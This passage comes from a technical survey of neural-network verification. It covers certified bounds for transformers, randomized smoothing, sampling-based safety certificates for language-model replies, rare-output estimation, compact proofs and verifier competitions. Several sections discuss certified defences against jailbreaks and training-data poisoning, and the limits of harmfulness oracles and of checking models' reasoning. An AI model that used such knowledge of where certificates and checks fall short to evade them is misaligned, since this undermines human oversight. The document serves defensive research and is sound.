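A verifier that reads the weights can avoid listing inputs. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the input set can be a box or ball around that vector. A proof for this region covers every token whose vector lies inside it. A counterexample is less useful because most points in the region don't correspond to any token, so it may be a vector that no text can produce.

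Attention makes the bounds hard to compute. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and each head combines information from different tokens in its own way. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the largest output of a single head is NP-hard when the vectors vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. The hardness comes from multiplying the attending token's vector by the vectors of the tokens it attends to, not from softmax. If the attending token stays fixed, a computer can find the exact maximum in polynomial time, which took a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head.

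The bounds also get looser with depth. Each GPT-2 block rescales token vectors using their variance, which is a sum of squares over 768 coordinates. If a vector can move by a total distance ρ, only one coordinate at a time can move by the full ρ. A method that bounds each square separately allows every coordinate to move that far at once, and so overestimates this second-order term by a factor of 767. Letting h1 and h2 both reach 2 in the example network is the same mistake. For the nonlinear part of one block's effect on the next, Ataei's theory predicted that CROWN would be too loose by a median factor of 140, and the measured bounds were even looser.

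These difficulties grow when a model generates text. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that changing one token therefore changes the probabilities of every later one. A 20-token reply from GPT-2 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms, compared with the ten labels available to a digit classifier.

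### Specification

A query needs an output condition that a computer can evaluate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. It instead uses an oracle, a program that reads a finished reply and returns pass or fail. The oracle can search for forbidden strings, analyse code for known weaknesses, or run a trained classifier.

Such substitutes can be wrong in both directions. One experiment in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms. A refusal that mentions one of the terms would count as harmful, and dangerous advice that avoids all three would count as safe. A trained classifier usually matches people's judgement better, but the guarantee is then about the classifier's labels, and the classifier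 is itself another unverified neural network.

Deception is harder to specify because it depends on more than the text. Whether the reply "The backup finished" is deceptive depends on whether the backup finished and on what the model had inferred about it. An oracle whose only input is the reply cannot distinguish an honest reply from a deceptive one.

### What people have verified in transformers

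The largest language model in the recent work is GPT-2 small, and the proofs for it cover one attention head at a time. Ataei let every token's vector move by a small fraction of its length and bounded how far the head's output could move in one direction. The tests covered all 144 heads on five prompts of about 20 tokens.

The table shows the median overestimate as a multiple of the output's real range of movement:

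| Allowed change per token | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.0093 |
| 0.5% | 0.636 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 2.17 | 0.098 |

At 1 percent, CROWN's error is more than twice the output's actual range. Ataei's method stays useful because it relaxes the head as a whole, but it is much slower, taking a median of 22 seconds per head with five tokens of context and 382 seconds with thirteen, compared with about 0.02 seconds for CROWN. Extending Ataei's method to several layers is an open problem.

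In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified complete text classifiers with one to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. The classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative. The verification covers changes to only one word's vector at a time.

Liu and colleagues improve the bounds on products. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, then a·b is at most 1 + a − b and also at most 1 − a + b. Earlier verifiers always used the same one of these two bounds. Liu and colleagues use a ReLU to express the smaller of the two, which lets them tune its slope as alpha-CROWN does. On six-layer models, their method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as before. The guarantee covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the certified distance.

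*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case of softmax from the ranges of its input scores. The method was tested on small attention networks that read a handwritten digit as 16 patches. When the network only had to tell zeros from ones, the method certified 91.6 percent of correctly classified images for pixel changes of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 26.0 percent for changes of 0.05. With all ten digits and changes of 0.02, it certified 12.9 percent. The bounds are loose even when softmax is treated exactly, because giving each score a separate range discards the connections between scores.

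The safeNLP benchmark is less relevant to language-model safety than its name suggests. Its classifiers perform tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Ladner and colleagues report complete success on it, but the verification queries leave out the language model that encodes the sentences, so the encoding of a rephrased question can fall outside the verified box.

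### Randomized smoothing

One way to reach larger networks is to change the classifier and prove something about the new version. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p above one half, the label stays the same for every change of length less than:

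σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so size matters only through the time each run takes. But p is unknown, and sampling can only bound it with some confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The guarantee therefore has a small probability of being wrong, and it covers only the smoothed classifier.

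*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet photographs within a radius of 0.5, which was far beyond what complete verifiers could handle. But the radius is small enough that a change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, alters each by a third of one brightness step.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the prompt, because text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), randomly changes characters in N copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) certifies the probability that SmoothLLM works. If the attack fails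 on each altered copy with probability α, this is the probability that it fails on at least half of the N copies. For α = 0.8 and N = 10, it is 99.4 percent.

The weak point is α, because the certificate calculates it by assuming that the attack always fails once k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls off gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that such attacks fail with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimates the numbers from two known attack methods. A new attack could be more likely to succeed after the same number of changes. These certificates therefore cover only attacks that behave as assumed, unlike the smoothing theorem for images, which covers every change within the radius.

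Voting can also protect against tampering with training data. Developers train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote on each token. If 70 of 100 models choose one token and 30 another, corrupting the data of up to 19 models cannot change the winner. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* extends this guarantee from single tokens to phrases and conversations. It certifies only that the vote never produces a specified harmful output, since a reply can be worded differently and still be harmless.

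### Statistical certificates

Another option is to replace "every input" with "almost every random input". Conformal prediction is a simple example. If we draw 99 random points from the example network's square, the y of the next random point will be no higher than the largest y among them with a probability of at least 99 percent. This works for any network, because the 100 draws are equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee fails if an attacker chooses the next point, or if the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the sample.

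The same kind of sampling can bound how often a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Nazeri and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. After n harmless replies and no harmful ones, its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). In most of their tests on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the interval was 0 to 26.4 percent, which corresponds to 12 harmless replies. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless replies.

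Their own method needs no confidence level. It treats all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and it searches for harmful branches using directions in the model's internal activations. The probabilities of the harmful branches it finds add up to a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of a harmful reply. For Phi-4 the highest bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which proves that harmful replies are possible but doesn't show that they occur in practice. Because the method gives only a lower bound, it can never show that a prompt is safe.

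BEAVER computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a reply passes. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks each finished one with the oracle. Suppose that finished replies with a total probability of 0.70 pass and 0.12 fail, leaving 0.18 unexplored. The probability of a passing reply is then between 0.70 and 0.88. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9 and safe otherwise, so this prompt is certainly risky. An earlier method, in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), also builds a tree of likely tokens, but drops the less likely ones and so verifies the model only partially.

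These are BEAVER's results on 300 adversarial prompts per task, listed as risky, safe and undecided:

| Model | Toxic text | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest image classifier in the competition. BEAVER can handle a model this large because it only runs the model, without bounding its layers, and it takes about two minutes per prompt. But each result covers a single prompt, and replies stop after 32 tokens. The number of likely branches grows with the length of the reply, so verifying a full-page answer is infeasible.

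Sampling can extend these results to a collection of prompts. In a third task, about leaking email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their collection were risky for each of five models. They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle, 22 percent of one model's final answers and 49 percent of the other's were risky, so checking the reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

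### Estimating very rare outputs

A model that handles a billion requests a day will produce a one-in-a-billion output about once a day. Ordinary sampling before release would almost certainly miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities without a guarantee.

Importance sampling draws more samples from regions where the rare output is more likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the example network, y exceeds 1.99 at about one point in 400. All of these points lie in the strip where x1 is above 0.9, which covers 5 percent of the square. A hundred samples from that strip will include about five points where y exceeds 1.99, and multiplying that 5 percent by the strip's 5 percent share of the square gives 0.25 percent, or one in 400. Other methods fit a distribution to the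 model's internal values and extrapolate to its extremes.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on small transformers with eight kinds of input, such as Spanish text and computer code. On one model, the best importance-sampling method had an average error score of 2.22, compared with 3.82 for the best extrapolation and 6.47 for always guessing the same number. On another model, the scores were 3.16, 4.94 and 6.87.

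Importance sampling works only if the search finds the right strip. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety check. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability. The paper's alternative reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each multiply to a probability of one in a billion. This makes estimation more practical, but the estimates still have no error bound.

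### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can greatly shorten a proof. A verifier that splits ReLUs and uses CROWN's bounds needs billions of cases to prove that the sum of 20 copies of the example network is at most 40.5. Someone who has worked out that no copy exceeds 2 can prove it in one line, because the sum is then at most 40.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs for one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Such a bound is weaker than a proof that the model is always right. They built the proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour.

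Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. It then only has to bound how much the smaller numbers can interfere. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this also makes the method a test of explanations, since a poor explanation yields a weak bound or a long proof.

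Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to small networks that learn group operations, a generalisation of addition, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their proofs took 30 percent of the time that brute force takes, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. These are still toy tasks where brute force is possible.

The main obstacle to verifying larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Trained weights follow a neat mechanism only approximately, and a proof must assume the worst about the deviations. Suppose each weight on the inputs of the example network is off by up to 0.01. A proof that uses only this limit must allow an extra 0.04 per copy, or 0.8 for 20 copies, so it can no longer show that the sum is at most 40.5. If the errors are random, the true maximum rises by only about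 0.2. Language models have billions of weights, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating the typical effect of the errors.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers argue that developers should design advanced AI from the start so that proofs about it are possible. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Its best argument is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust. An AI could learn a skill as a neural network, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its requirements, so nobody would have to verify the network.

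AI seems able to take over much of the work, given that a coding agent helped build the competition's second-best verifier in two months. It is less clear which skills anyone can rewrite as code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, notes that a physicist can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm that they have discovered, but not the image processing by which they recognise their mother. Holding a conversation is much more like recognising a face, so this approach offers little for the tasks that people use language models for.

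*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts: a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. The proof that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable already fits this framework, and it covers only what the simulation includes.

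Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers of advanced AI are in the physical world. A proof is only as reliable as the model that links the two. For example, proving that a new molecule will harm nobody would require a reliable model of human biology, which faster theorem proving would not provide.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their framework's guarantee depends on the world model, but they argue, in effect, that the model need not be complete if it is cautious and allows for more outcomes than can really occur. This is a relaxation, and it has the same drawback as loose bounds on a neuron. If a world model allows for every way a conversation might affect someone, some of those outcomes will be harmful, and the verifier will reject nearly every reply.

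Dickson's objection is weaker for narrow systems. The ACAS Xu proofs also depend on a simplified description of the world, but they are still useful because distance, angle and speed capture most of what matters when two aircraft meet. The Singapore Consensus also allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. A formal guarantee is a realistic goal for a component such as a controller or a filter on permitted actions. For a general-purpose assistant, the critics currently have the better case, because nobody has a world model in which a verifier could check whether an action harms someone.

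## What a single counterexample shows and why verifiers stop there

When a verifier reaches an answer, it is often that the property fails. More than a third of the queries that alpha-beta-CROWN solved in the 2026 competition ended this way, each with one violating input. That input proves the property false, but it doesn't show how many other violations exist, where they are, which inputs matter, or why the network behaves this way.

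The point (1, 0), where y = 2, refutes property B, the claim that y is at most 1.5 everywhere on the square. This takes no information about the rest of the square, and it provides almost none. The same witness refutes three very different claims:

| Claim | Share of the square where it fails |
|---|---|
| y is at most 1.99 | 0.25% |
| y is at most 1.5 (property B) | 14% |
| y is at most −1 | 100% |

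Because the network's output changes continuously, points close enough to (1, 0) also violate B, so there are infinitely many violations. How close they must be depends on how fast the output can change. In the example, moving each input by at most d changes y by at most 2d, so B fails at every point that differs from (1, 0) by less than 0.25 in each coordinate. Finding this limit requires the weights, not just the witness. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) treats counting the violating inputs as a separate problem that extends the yes-or-no question verifiers answer.

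A single witness can also mislead a developer about which inputs matter. At (1, 0), x2 is irrelevant, because y = 2 all along the right edge. The point (0.6, 0.95) also violates B, with y = 1.55, but setting x2 to 0 there lowers y to 1.2 and removes the violation.

A counterexample also does not show whether the network or the property is at fault. The ACAS Xu networks violated a property about "clear of conflict", yet their behaviour was acceptable. Some properties, such as local robustness, combine several claims. Finding an image that the network mistakes for a 7 does not show whether it would mistake another image in the same set for a 3.

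### Why the search ends after one

Verifiers stop at one counterexample mainly because their task is to determine whether a violating input exists, and one such input is enough to establish that. But NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can construct and draw the complete set of counterexamples, at least for networks small enough for exact analysis. In the competition, as Ladner and colleagues describe, it first tries a fixed number of sample inputs and starts its set-based analysis only if none of them violates the property.

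A single point is also much easier to check than a region. The statement "B fails wherever x1 is above 0.75" would be more useful to a developer, but it covers infinitely many points and so needs a proof. In the example, the proof is short because a ReLU's output is never less than its input, so y is at least 2·x1. For a large network, proving such a statement is another verification query, with the same loose bounds and case splits.

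Branch and bound stops at the first counterexample and discards the bounds it has computed. On property B, CROWN's initial bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. This bound is largest at x1 = 1, where the verifier tries a point, finds a violation and stops before making any splits. The same bound proves that B holds wherever x1 is at most −0.5, which is a quarter of the square. The verifier doesn't report this result, although keeping it would take almost no extra computation, so the omission is a design choice. Determining where B holds across the rest of the square would take more work, since the verifier would have to settle every remaining subproblem.

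Many verifiers never get as far as branch and bound when a property fails, because a gradient attack finds a violation first. An attack evaluates the network at individual points, so a point is all it can return. SuperSimple gives a sense of how much attacks can do. All of its counterexamples came from its attack, because its bound propagation can only prove properties. On the 16 benchmarks where both it and alpha-beta-CROWN have listed results, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,087:

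| Benchmarks | SuperSimple | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 |
| sat_relu | 34 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |
| the other 13 | 311 | 330 |

Most of the gap comes from sat_relu and SoundnessBench, which researchers built to test verifiers. On the other benchmarks, a simple attack finds nearly as many violations as the best tool. The totals don't show how alpha-beta-CROWN found its counterexamples, but an attack could probably have found most of them.

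The violations that attacks find are not a representative sample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted counterexamples during training and kept only those missed by both an attack with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps and AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. These counterexamples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from right to wrong.

The example network has the opposite bias. An attack that keeps increasing y either gets stuck or ends on the right edge of the square. A thousand runs would return hundreds of different points, all with x1 = 1, although B also fails well inside the square. More witnesses from the same attack are therefore weak evidence of how far the failure extends.

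Competition scoring gives developers no reason to go beyond one valid counterexample per query, because a second earns no points. The organizers ignore the output value a tool submits with its counterexample and compute it themselves from the input. Speed earns no bonus, so a tool could use its remaining time to work out a fuller answer without losing points, but the result format accepts only one input.

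Tools lose many points, however, if they fail to provide a valid input. David Shriver's tool Agate had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. The organizers counted 955 of its answers as incorrect and deducted 150 points for each, and it finished last with a score of zero. Many of its verdicts were probably right. On safeNLP, for example, it received 661 penalties, nearly the same as the number of queries in which the best tools found violations (662).

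These rules reinforce the habit more than they explain it. Reluplex already reported single inputs in 2017, three years before the first competition.

### Traces in software and control

Software verifiers can also disprove a property with one bad run of a program, but that run passes through steps that a programmer wrote. *Software Verification Witnesses 2.0* (Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2024) gives an example in a standard format for describing such runs. In the file a.c, the variable x equals 1024 at line 3, the condition at line 5 is false, and the violation occurs at line 10. Each entry is a waypoint, which is a place in the source code, usually with a condition attached. Waypoints can also mark where the program enters or leaves a function, or exclude runs that pass through a given place.

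A software violation witness doesn't have to fix every value, so one witness can cover many runs. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to one of the leading tools, describes a witness as a set of paths through the program that lead to the violation. If the program is supposed to stop eventually, a violation is a run that goes on forever, and the witness is a lasso, which is a finite path that leads into a loop.

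These formats exist mainly so that other people and tools can reproduce a bug. Beyer recounts in *Software Verification and Verifiable Witnesses (Report on SV-COMP 2015)* that verifiers used to report error paths in incompatible formats, often with too little detail to reproduce the bug. In *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a newer exchange format, a witness should contain enough information to make checking it simpler than the original verification task.

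The annual software verification competition rewards verifiers for only one counterexample per task. Beyer and Strejček describe the rules in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task, and a separate program, called a validator, then gets a minute and a half to confirm any violation it reports. The verifier earns two points for a correct proof, one for a confirmed violation and none for an unconfirmed one, and it loses 16 for a false alarm. More witnesses for the same task earn nothing, so software verifiers also have no incentive to find a second one. Unlike with a neural network, though, a programmer can use the one witness to see where to look for the bug.

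In a closed-loop control system, the network's decisions change the situation it has to respond to next, so a counterexample is a whole trajectory. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that verify such systems. In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools check whether the gap becomes too small within 5 seconds. The network makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so a violating run contains up to 50 decisions. An engineer can see from the run when the gap became too small and what the controller was doing before that.

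In another problem, an aircraft receives a new advisory each second, such as "do not climb" or "descend". In a violating run, the system might advise "clear of conflict" for several seconds and then issue the climb advisory too late. Each ACAS Xu query covers only one decision, so its witnesses cannot show a sequence like this.

Trajectories are harder to check than single inputs because computers simulate motion approximately. A run that seems to end in a collision might not do so in the exact model. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the property, CORA repeats it with guaranteed bounds on the state at every moment. JuliaReach, another entrant, picks a starting point and also computes guaranteed bounds from there.

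### Why neuron values are a poor substitute

Running a network on a witness also produces a kind of trace. At (1, 0), both hidden neurons are on and each outputs 1. A ReLU works like an "if" statement, so the activation pattern resembles the list of branches that a program took. Any verifier could add these values to its report by running the network once.

They would be much less useful than a program trace, because nobody chose what the neurons test for. A programmer wrote the condition at line 5 for a reason and can usually still read it. It is easy to see that h1 in the example network tests whether x1 + x2 is positive. But in an ACAS Xu network, a neuron in the last hidden layer depends on up to 250 neurons in earlier layers, and finding out what it responds to is a research problem.

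The values also depend on arbitrary choices. Multiplying the weights going into h1 by 10 and dividing the weight coming out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it changes h1 at (1, 0) from 1 to 10. Relusplitter even changes which neurons exist without affecting the output.

The trace also doesn't show what to fix. At (1, 0), h1 and h2 contribute equally to the violation. Halving the weight on h2 lowers y there to 1.5, which satisfies B. But y is still 2 at (1, 1), where h2 is off, so the property remains false. A program bug can also have several causes, but its trace often includes a line that is visibly wrong.

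Computer circuits also have unnamed internal values, but verification engineers can work around this. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) presents CPV, a tool that turns a C program into a circuit and runs hardware verifiers on it. CPV then translates any violation in the circuit back into steps of the original program, so that a programmer can use it. This doesn't work for a trained network, because it has no original program to translate back to.

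### Counterexamples that fail to replay

A counterexample found on one machine may not violate the property on another, because the two machines' arithmetic can differ. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so their outputs can differ slightly.

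In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. The organizers hadn't noticed this problem in earlier years, and they published two sets of results. They counted 62 incorrect answers with no tolerance for rounding and 495 with a tolerance of one millionth. The count rose because each additional counterexample they accepted could contradict tools that had reported "holds". SobolBox, which reports "holds" based on sampled outputs instead of a proof, accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors.

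A tolerance can also make a true property look false. In the example network, y is always at most 2. If the checker counts any output above 1.9999 as a violation, (1, 0) becomes a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly proved the property appears to be wrong.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organizers then run the network with fixed software versions and sort the result into one of three classes:

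- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that reported "holds" gets a penalty.
- If it comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but tools that reported "holds" get no penalty.
- Otherwise the counterexample is invalid.

Under this rule, one tool can earn full points for proving that y is at most 2 while another earns them for "refuting" it with (1, 0). The organizers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of the arithmetic. Rounding can also make proofs wrong, and these errors are harder to detect because a proof has no single input to replay.

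A tool that stops at the first violation may return a point where y is barely above property B's limit of 1.5. A few more steps would often find a violation with a safer margin. At (1, 0), for example, y exceeds the limit by 0.5, far more than any rounding error in such a small network. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware.

### When one is enough

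A counterexample that violates the property by a clear margin is the most trustworthy result a verifier can produce, because it remains valid even if the tool has bugs or its reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. For example, vibecheck's proofs are only as reliable as its AI-written code, but a single run of the network can confirm each of its counterexamples.

Finding a single counterexample also takes little compute, as SuperSimple's results on a machine without a GPU show. Developers can add counterexamples to the training data with the correct answer, or keep them as tests for later versions of the network. If a requirement allows no exceptions, one violation is enough to reject the network. For example, an engineer who learns that a flight controller can cause a collision in one permitted situation doesn't need to know how many other such situations there are before grounding it.

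This defence is weaker for properties that most networks violate. The 2026 competition's extended track included 50 queries about monotonicity, the property that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases, on 31 ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found a counterexample to every query. These verdicts are certain and probably took little compute, but they are the same for all 31 networks. An engineer choosing between the networks would need to know how often each one violates the property and by how much, and 50 isolated inputs cannot show that.

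## Timeouts, wrong verdicts and checkable proofs

A verifier's counterexample can be checked, but its other two answers, "unknown" and "holds", usually come with no evidence to check. An "unknown" answer also omits anything the verifier proved before it stopped, and a "holds" answer can be wrong.

### What an unfinished run already contains

CROWN's upper bound of 3 on the example network's output is above the limits in both property A (2.5) and property B (1.5), so it settles neither. A verifier that stops there returns "unknown" for both, although A is true and B is false.

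With a little more work, the verifier could report that B holds wherever x1 is at most 0.25 and is undecided elsewhere, instead of reporting "unknown". On the half of the square where x1 is at most 0, the upper bound falls to 4/3, which proves B for 50 percent of the inputs. On the strip where x1 is between 0 and 0.5, the bound is 1.2·x1 + 1.2. This stays within 1.5 up to x1 = 0.25, which proves B for another 12.5 percent.

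Partial coverage would also help distinguish the two properties. For A, bounding three strips is enough to reach 100 percent. For B, coverage cannot exceed 86 percent, because the property fails on the other 14 percent of the square. Coverage that stops rising is only a hint of a violation, though, since loose bounds have the same effect.

The percentage of the input box on which a property has been proved becomes misleading when there are many inputs. In the 3,072-dimensional box around a CIFAR-10 photograph, the images in which every value changes by at most 99 percent of the permitted amount make up only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. A verifier could therefore prove the property on 99.99 percent of the box without proving it for any of these images. Reporting the largest distance for which the proof succeeds would be more useful for such a query.

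Some tools compute much of what such a report needs. Ladner and colleagues describe how CORA repeatedly encloses the inputs that might violate the property, so the property holds everywhere outside the enclosure. But such a report would earn no points in the competition. A tool may also return "unknown" on an easy query. SobolBox does so for any network with more than 21,201 varying inputs, because its sampling method cannot handle more.

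### Queries with known answers

If every tool times out on a query, nobody learns whether the property holds. Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem with VeriStress-GT, a generator that builds networks whose robustness follows from their construction. It can make the queries gradually harder without changing the right answer.

One of its nine constructions uses pairs of ReLUs that are never both off. A pair with a single input x between −1 and 1 might have these inputs:

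- z1 = x + 0.1
- z2 = −x + 0.1

Both z1 and z2 range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. But z1 + z2 is always 0.2, so the larger of the two is always at least 0.1. The network computes the larger ReLU output in each pair, and the smallest of these is the correct label's score. All other labels score 0, so the correct label always wins by at least 0.1.

Interval bounds don't account for the connection between the two neurons, so they allow both ReLUs to output 0 at once. This gives the pair a lower bound of 0 instead of 0.1. Taking the minimum over two pairs requires a subtraction, which reduces the lower bound to −2.2. The tests used up to 128 pairs.

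Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 robust queries, on a server without GPUs and with a limit of 600 seconds for most queries:

| Tool | Holds | Violated (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

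The last two columns overlap, since PyRAT's 40 errors include 22 queries that a more detailed table lists as timeouts. PyRAT proved all 14 queries with paired ReLUs, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2, while nnenum did not support these networks. All five tools proved all 50 queries about networks in which each layer shrinks the differences between inputs.

Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For 22 networks built from polynomials, the evidence of robustness is that a numerical search from 50 starting points found no violation. For another 31, the evidence is a robust radius from an optimization program, which itself uses rounded arithmetic.

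### What predicts a timeout

Troxell and colleagues also propose a Difficulty Profile, five numbers that anyone can estimate without running a complete verifier. The last column gives the values for property A, assuming many evenly spread samples:

| Component | What it measures | Property A |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | the smallest margin by which the property holds at any sampled input | 0.5 |
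| Relative interval gap | how far the interval bound on the margin falls below the sampled minimum, divided by that minimum | 4 |
| Unstable fraction | the share of neurons that are unstable | 100% |
| Local-region complexity | the logarithm of the number of different slopes at the sampled inputs | 1.4 |
| Effective gradient dimension | the average number of inputs over which the output's sensitivity is spread | 1.25 |

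The interval gap is 4 because intervals allow y to reach 4. The margin would then be −1.5, which is 2 below the true minimum of 0.5. The slopes come from the four triangles.

In a standard benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 of 90 queries have relative interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues concluded that loose bounds are the main obstacle in this benchmark. In a benchmark of small convolutional networks, they singled out seven queries that at most two tools could prove, all with an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. They found that the unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when this dimension was small. They dropped parameter count from the profile because it doesn't separate easy large networks from hard small ones.

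These comparisons don't isolate a cause, because the queries in a benchmark differ in many ways at once. One construction provides better evidence. Its output barely changes for most changes of the input and has the same slope at every sampled point. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out on it as the interval gap grew, so loose bounds alone can cause slowdowns and timeouts.

A timeout also gives little indication of how close a tool was to finishing. In one experiment, alpha-beta-CROWN had to prove that polynomial networks were robust on input sets close to a known decision boundary. With a buffer of 0.005 between the input set and the boundary, it proved all five queries in about 8 seconds each. With a buffer of 0.0001, it proved one in 8 seconds and did not finish the other four within 300 seconds.

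Troxell and colleagues also link timeouts to the degree of the polynomial, but their results suggest that it also matters whether the degree is odd or even. With the buffer at 0.005, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 12 selected networks with even degrees, which went up to 22, but none of the four with odd degrees, which ranged from 17 to 21. Odd powers curve downwards for negative numbers and upwards for positive ones, which may make them harder to enclose between two lines.

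### Wrong verdicts

Tools falsely reported a violation eight times in the VeriStress-GT test. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. When they set the permitted change to 99.9 percent of the robust radius, several tools reported violations that lie just outside the input set.

A false "holds" is more dangerous, and robust queries cannot reveal one. Troxell and colleagues found false "holds" verdicts by using separate queries that they knew to be violated. One unnamed tool checked the possible wrong labels one by one in a preliminary step but kept only the last result. If an image could be misclassified as a 3 but not as a 9, and 9 was checked last, the tool could report that the property holds. The developers have since fixed this.

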